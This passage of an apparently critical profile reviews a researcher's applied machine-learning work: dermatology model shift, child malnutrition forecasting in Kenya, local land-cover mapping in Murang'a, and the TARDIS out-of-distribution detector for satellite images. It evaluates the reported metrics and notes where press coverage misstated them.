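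In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) examined the diseases in the data as well as skin tone. They took a model trained on skin cancer images and tested it on a collection made up mostly of other conditions, such as eczema and infections. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its recall across categories, fell from 0.62 to 0.21. When they compared skin tones on similar diseases, the gap between the best and worst groups was only 0.10 to 0.18 across four models. The worst group was the lightest for one model and the darkest for another.

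The tone comparison used only 55 to 77 test images per group and had two categories, while the disease comparison had seven, so the sizes of the two effects are not strictly comparable. Kunwor and colleagues also acknowledge that earlier studies found lower accuracy on darker skin. Still, the drop on unfamiliar diseases is large enough to suggest that adding more pictures of the same cancers on dark skin would not be enough. A clinic that mostly treats eczema and infections also needs a model trained on images of those diseases.

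## Forecasts and maps made with public bodies in Africa

At Microsoft, Tadesse has mostly built forecasts and maps with the organisations meant to use them. Two of the largest projects are in Kenya. One forecasts child malnutrition with the Ministry of Health and the charity Amref Health Africa, and the other maps land use with the Kenya Space Agency.

### Forecasting child malnutrition

Acute malnutrition, or wasting, is rapid weight loss caused by hunger or illness. A 2022 survey found it in 5% of Kenyan children under five, but such surveys take place only about every five years. Clinics report every month through DHIS2 (District Health Information Software 2), an open-source system that Kenya and many other countries use to collect routine health data. In *Forecasting acute childhood malnutrition in Kenya using machine learning and diverse sets of indicators*, Tadesse, Ferguson and colleagues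 (2025) used these reports to forecast malnutrition one, three and six months ahead.

According to USC Viterbi Magazine's *‘Children Are Sick … Dying Unnecessarily.’ Can AI Help Remedy This?*, Laura Ferguson, a public health researcher at the University of Southern California (USC), had the idea and brought in USC computer scientist Bistra Dilkina. Microsoft's lab gave them a grant, then developed and tested the model with Dilkina's team. Amref helped them get the ministry's data.

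The data came from 17,324 health facilities in 320 sub-counties and covered January 2019 to February 2024. For each sub-county and month, the researchers calculated the share of children visiting a facility who were acutely malnourished. They put each rate into one of five risk bands: under 3%, 3–10%, 10–15%, 15–30%, and 30% or more. About 81% of the monthly rates were below 10%, and about 5% were in the top band.

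They tried several inputs, separately and together. These included the malnutrition rate in each of the previous three months and clinical indicators such as low birth weight and treatment for diarrhoea. They also used satellite estimates of gross primary productivity (GPP), the rate at which plants turn sunlight into chemical energy, as a rough sign of crop health.

The simplest of the three forecasting methods averages past malnutrition rates, which the researchers describe as close to the ministry's current practice. Logistic regression weighs the inputs in a single formula. Gradient boosting builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

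The researchers trained the models on data up to September 2022 and tested them on the following 12 months. This is a better design than the random splits in some of Tadesse's earlier work, because a real forecaster has no data from the future. The table shows the AUC for each combination, averaged over the five bands.

| Input | Method | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past malnutrition rates | Averaging | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
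| Past malnutrition rates | Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Past malnutrition rates | Gradient boosting | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Clinical indicators | Gradient boosting | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Past rates and clinical indicators | Gradient boosting | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Satellite data (240 sub-counties) | Gradient boosting | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

Gradient boosting did just as well with past malnutrition rates alone as with clinical indicators added. Its improvement over averaging therefore came from making better use of those rates, not from the broader data that most public accounts emphasise.

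The satellite-only model is more useful than its score implies, because it can make forecasts where clinics report late or not at all. But its AUC is nearly the same for forecasts one month ahead and six months ahead. This suggests that it mostly separates dry places from green ones, which differ in malnutrition year after year, and detects little of the month-to-month change.

### How good the forecasts are

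The AUC measures only how well a model ranks cases, so an AUC of 0.89 does not mean that 89% of the forecasts are right. Accuracy was 0.69 to 0.72 for gradient boosting with clinic and satellite data, so about three forecasts in ten gave the wrong band.

USC's press release, *New Study Shows AI Can Predict Child Malnutrition, Support Prevention Efforts* (Dawson, 2025), nevertheless gave the AUC figures as "89% accuracy" at one month and "86% accuracy" at six. SciDev.Net repeated them in *AI model predicts malnutrition six months ahead* (2025). Members of the research team made the same mistake in *Child malnutrition in Kenya*, an article that the vaccine alliance Gavi published.

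An accuracy of about 0.7 is a fair result with five bands to choose from. Two of the bands contain 81% of the cases, so always predicting the more common of the two would be right at least 40% of the time. Tadesse and colleagues compare their figure with the 0.59 to 0.63 that Backer and Billing reported for 36 African countries, but acknowledge that the two studies used different data and covered different areas.

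The comparison with averaging probably overstates the new models' advantage. Gradient boosting gives a separate probability for each band, whereas an average is a single number. Ranking sub-counties by that number works well for the top band but badly for a middle one, where the sub-counties that belong in the band rank neither highest nor lowest. The one-month scores fit this explanation. Averaging had an AUC of 0.91 for the top band and 0.64 for the 10–15% band, compared with 0.98 and 0.83 for gradient boosting. The researchers don't explain how they converted the average into a score for each band.

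It is also unclear whether the ministry averages recent months. In the Gavi article, the team writes that if malnutrition rises in a certain month, officials expect it to rise in that month in later years too. The obvious test of that practice would be to forecast each month from the same month a year earlier.

The harder task for an early warning system is detecting changes in malnutrition rates. Average rates ranged from 2% in Siaya County to 38% in Turkana, so a model can score well just by learning which places are usually worse off. Dilkina told USC Viterbi Magazine that the model predicts moves from low to high rates "fairly well". The published scores do not show this, because they combine sub-counties whose rates were changing with others that stayed in the same band throughout. A separate score for the months in which a sub-county moved up a band would show how well the model predicts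 such moves.

The clinic data have serious gaps too. They leave out children whose families can't afford a visit or prefer other kinds of care. Peter Ofware, who runs the Kenyan office of the nutrition charity Helen Keller International and had no part in the study, told SciDev.Net that facilities typically screen children for malnutrition only where they can also treat it. Tadesse and colleagues add that they can't tell whether a zero means no child was malnourished or nobody filed a report. If many zeros are missing reports, a sub-county with poor records would look healthy, and a forecast of continued zeros there would be counted as correct.

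### Evidence from household surveys

Researchers at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine and UNICEF avoided some of these problems by using surveys in which children were weighed and measured at home. *Predicting the burden of acute malnutrition in drought-prone regions of Kenya* (Checchi, AbuKoura and colleagues, 2026) used measurements of 44,218 children in ten dry counties from 2015 to 2019, a period that included a major drought. The researchers tried to estimate how common malnutrition was in each surveyed area from other data, including rainfall, vegetation, maize prices, conflict and admissions for malnutrition.

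The better of Checchi and colleagues' two kinds of model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Its estimate was within two percentage points of the survey result in 28 of 67 cases and within five points in 48. It also identified 17 of the 23 areas where at least 20% of children were malnourished. The researchers call the performance moderate and say it is "unclear" whether the models are better than experts.

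This doesn't contradict the Microsoft and USC study, because the two studies used different outcomes, periods and inputs. Checchi and colleagues also estimated current malnutrition rather than forecasting it, and they had no series of recent monthly rates for each area, which was the most useful input in the other study. Neither study compared its model with forecasts from Kenyan nutrition officers, and until someone does, the claim that machine learning would improve the officers' decisions remains untested.

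### The promised dashboard

The researchers planned to deliver the forecasts through a dashboard, a website with maps that officials could use without technical training. In Microsoft's *Curbing malnutrition with AI* (2024), Tadesse said that it "will change the way partners intervene" by helping them act on evidence and in time. The team had a prototype by May 2025. Dilkina and Ferguson were still refining it with the ministry and Amref when they wrote the article that Gavi published. USC Viterbi's *Child malnutrition in Kenya* (2025) dates that article to October 2025.

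As of early December 2026, there were no public reports of the dashboard being in routine use. It may be running unannounced inside the ministry, but given how much publicity the project received, a launch would probably have been announced.

*Machine learning forecasts of child malnutrition integrated into Kenya’s drought early warning* (2026), an April announcement from the International Livestock Research Institute (ILRI), describes a different model, first developed at the University of California, Berkeley. Kenya's National Drought Management Authority has made it part of its early warning process and can now run and update it independently. Like the other model, it forecasts one, three and six months ahead and relies heavily on past malnutrition, but its data come from the authority's own monthly measurements of children's upper arms. ILRI calls it the first method in Kenya's early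 warning system designed to anticipate food emergencies among children.

The two tools could complement each other, because the authority's system is aimed at drought while the clinic data cover the whole country. The Microsoft and USC model could be most useful in western and central Kenya, where malnutrition is lower and more variable.

Amref Health Africa has said that, with the forecasts, it would review its health data monthly instead of twice a year and move staff and food supplements to threatened areas sooner. It also hopes to measure its impact by treating the forecast as the level of malnutrition to expect without its help. That would not work as described, because the model was trained on data from years when Amref was already active in Kenya. The forecast therefore includes the usual effect of its programmes, and a lower rate than forecast could equally be due to good rains. Comparing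 similar areas with and without a new programme would be more reliable.

### Mapping land in Murang'a

Land-cover maps label each patch of ground as a type such as crops, trees or buildings. Governments need them before they can map individual crops or estimate harvests. Several free maps cover the whole world, but they can be poor in Africa, partly because few of the labelled examples used to make them come from there. In *Local vs. Global*, Tadesse, Robinson and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model trained on local examples would do better than these maps in Murang'a, a farming county of about 2,560 square kilometres chosen by the Kenya Space Agency. The co-authors included three people from the agency and one from Clark University in the United States.

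The main obstacle was the cost of detailed images. The team had images from the company Maxar with pixels about 33 centimetres wide, but only for half the county. Similar archive images cost at least $17.50 per square kilometre, or about $45,000 for all of Murang'a. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images of the whole county, but their pixels are ten metres wide, so a small house fills about one pixel or less.

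The team combined the two with a "teacher" and a "student" model. Local experts first drew 11,382 outlines of fields, trees, buildings and other kinds of land on the detailed images, and the team added buildings and roads from OpenStreetMap, a public map that volunteers edit. The team trained the teacher on these outlines and used it to label the rest of the detailed images. They then trained the student to reproduce all of these labels from the free images, so that it could map the half of the county that the detailed images did not cover. The teacher's labels contain errors, but they provided about 1.9 million training examples, far more than people could have drawn. Tadesse had already worked on a similar shortage of labels in the cropland study with Hacheme and colleagues.

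The local map had an average F1 score of 0.43 across seven kinds of land, compared with 0.29 for the best global map, made by the mapping company ESRI. The local map's average overlap with the experts' outlines was 0.46, compared with 0.25.

| Map | Average F1 | F1 for crops | Crops, share of county | Trees | Built-up land |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Dynamic World | 0.19 | 0.16 | 13% | 58% | 20% |
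| European Space Agency | 0.08 | 0.53 | 17% | 39% | 2% |
| ESRI | 0.29 | 0.63 | 40% | 23% | 18% |
| Local map | 0.43 | 0.91 | 51% | 20% | 21% |

The average scores come from all the labelled examples, including those from the 70% of the area that the team used for training. This gives the local map an advantage over the global ones, possibly a substantial one. The teacher's F1 score was 0.50 on all the examples but 0.40 on the part held back for testing.

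The crop scores are better evidence because they come from a separate set of examples that the experts drew later. But that set contains only crops and buildings, so labeling grass, shrubs or trees as crops would not lower a map's score. Tadesse and colleagues found that their teacher model made these mistakes. The local map shows more cropland than any of the others, and these scores can't show whether that is too much.

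The global maps conflict with one another. Google's map shows trees on more than half of Murang'a, while ESRI's shows them on less than a quarter. No two global maps had an agreement rate above 0.30, and the local map's highest rate was 0.34, with ESRI's. If the rate is the share of matching pixels, which the team does not specify, placing each kind of land at random in the same proportions would produce a rate of about 0.29. The disagreement is a good reason not to rely on a single global map in Murang'a, but only site visits could show which map is right, and the team says they are still needed.

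Another weakness is that the student used one combined image for all of 2022, although a field can look like bare ground before planting and like grassland soon after. Planned improvements include using images from several seasons and covering all of Kenya.

This project progressed further into practical use than the malnutrition dashboard. The Kenya Space Agency presents the map on its page about farming in Murang'a. Tadesse and colleagues report that the agency has deployed a preliminary version and that partners use it to map crop types and estimate yields. A journal version, *Enhancing Food Security with High-Quality Land-Use and Land-Cover Maps*, followed in 2025.

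### Detecting unfamiliar satellite images

*Distribution Shifts at Scale* (Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues, 2024) presents TARDIS, a detector for out-of-distribution images, meaning those unlike a model's training data. Users of a global map need to know which of the images behind it were out-of-distribution, because a model trained mostly on European farmland will still draw field boundaries in the Sahara. Burak Ekim, a researcher from the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, did the work during a residency at Microsoft, supervised by Tadesse and Caleb Robinson.

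Like the skin-image detector from Tadesse's time at IBM, TARDIS uses a network's internal activations. It runs training images and images from new places through the network, then sorts them all into clusters with similar activations. If training images make up less than about a tenth of a cluster, it labels the new images in that cluster as unfamiliar. It then trains a simple classifier on these labels to estimate the probability that any later image is unfamiliar. Nobody has to label unfamiliar examples by hand, and the original network remains unchanged.

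Ekim and colleagues ran 17 tests, such as training a model on western Europe and testing it on eastern Europe, or leaving out one category of land cover. In 13 of them, the detector's AUC did not differ significantly from that of a detector trained on the true labels. The AUC was 1.00 when sea and lakes were left out, but 0.56, little better than guessing, when highways were left out. Even the detector trained on the true labels reached only 0.63 on highways.

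The comparison with other methods is harder to trust. Ekim and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.95 for TARDIS on the ten tests with a missing category, compared with 0.85 to 0.93 for five other methods. But the results they give for those ten tests average about 0.88, which would put TARDIS behind four of the five. The two figures may come from different settings, but until that is clear, TARDIS's main advantage is its convenience.

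The team also applied it to a model that finds field boundaries, using 1,200 random places around the world. It mostly flagged deserts and polar regions, which is sensible but not very useful, since few people need to map fields there. Its scores for individual countries may be more helpful. They tended to be less clear-cut where the boundary model performed badly, as in Portugal, Cambodia and Vietnam, so researchers could use them to decide where to collect more labels.

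The researchers estimate that TARDIS could screen mainland Africa in under four hours on one graphics processor. The estimate appears to include only the final classification step, not the time needed to run the images through the network first.

### Public statements

In the Dawson press release, Tadesse called the malnutrition project important because Africa faces "major food insecurity exacerbated by climate change". He told Amref Health Africa that the health ministry's data were too extensive to process by hand, and that the model "could be calibrated to address different and future humanitarian crises". Such reuse is plausible because about 80 low- and middle-income countries use DHIS2, but the published tests cover only Kenya.

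He gave a keynote in Macau titled "Problem-driven and Data-centric AI for Societal Impact", according to *Keynote Speech*, a United Nations University event page. The title describes the Murang'a project well, since the space agency chose the county and most of the team's effort went into producing better labels rather than a new kind of model.

Tadesse is also a co-author of *AI and the Future of Work in Africa*, a 2024 white paper on what generative AI could mean for jobs on the continent. The paper came out of a workshop in Nairobi. It has dozens of authors from companies, universities and other organisations, so its recommendations don't necessarily reflect his personal views.
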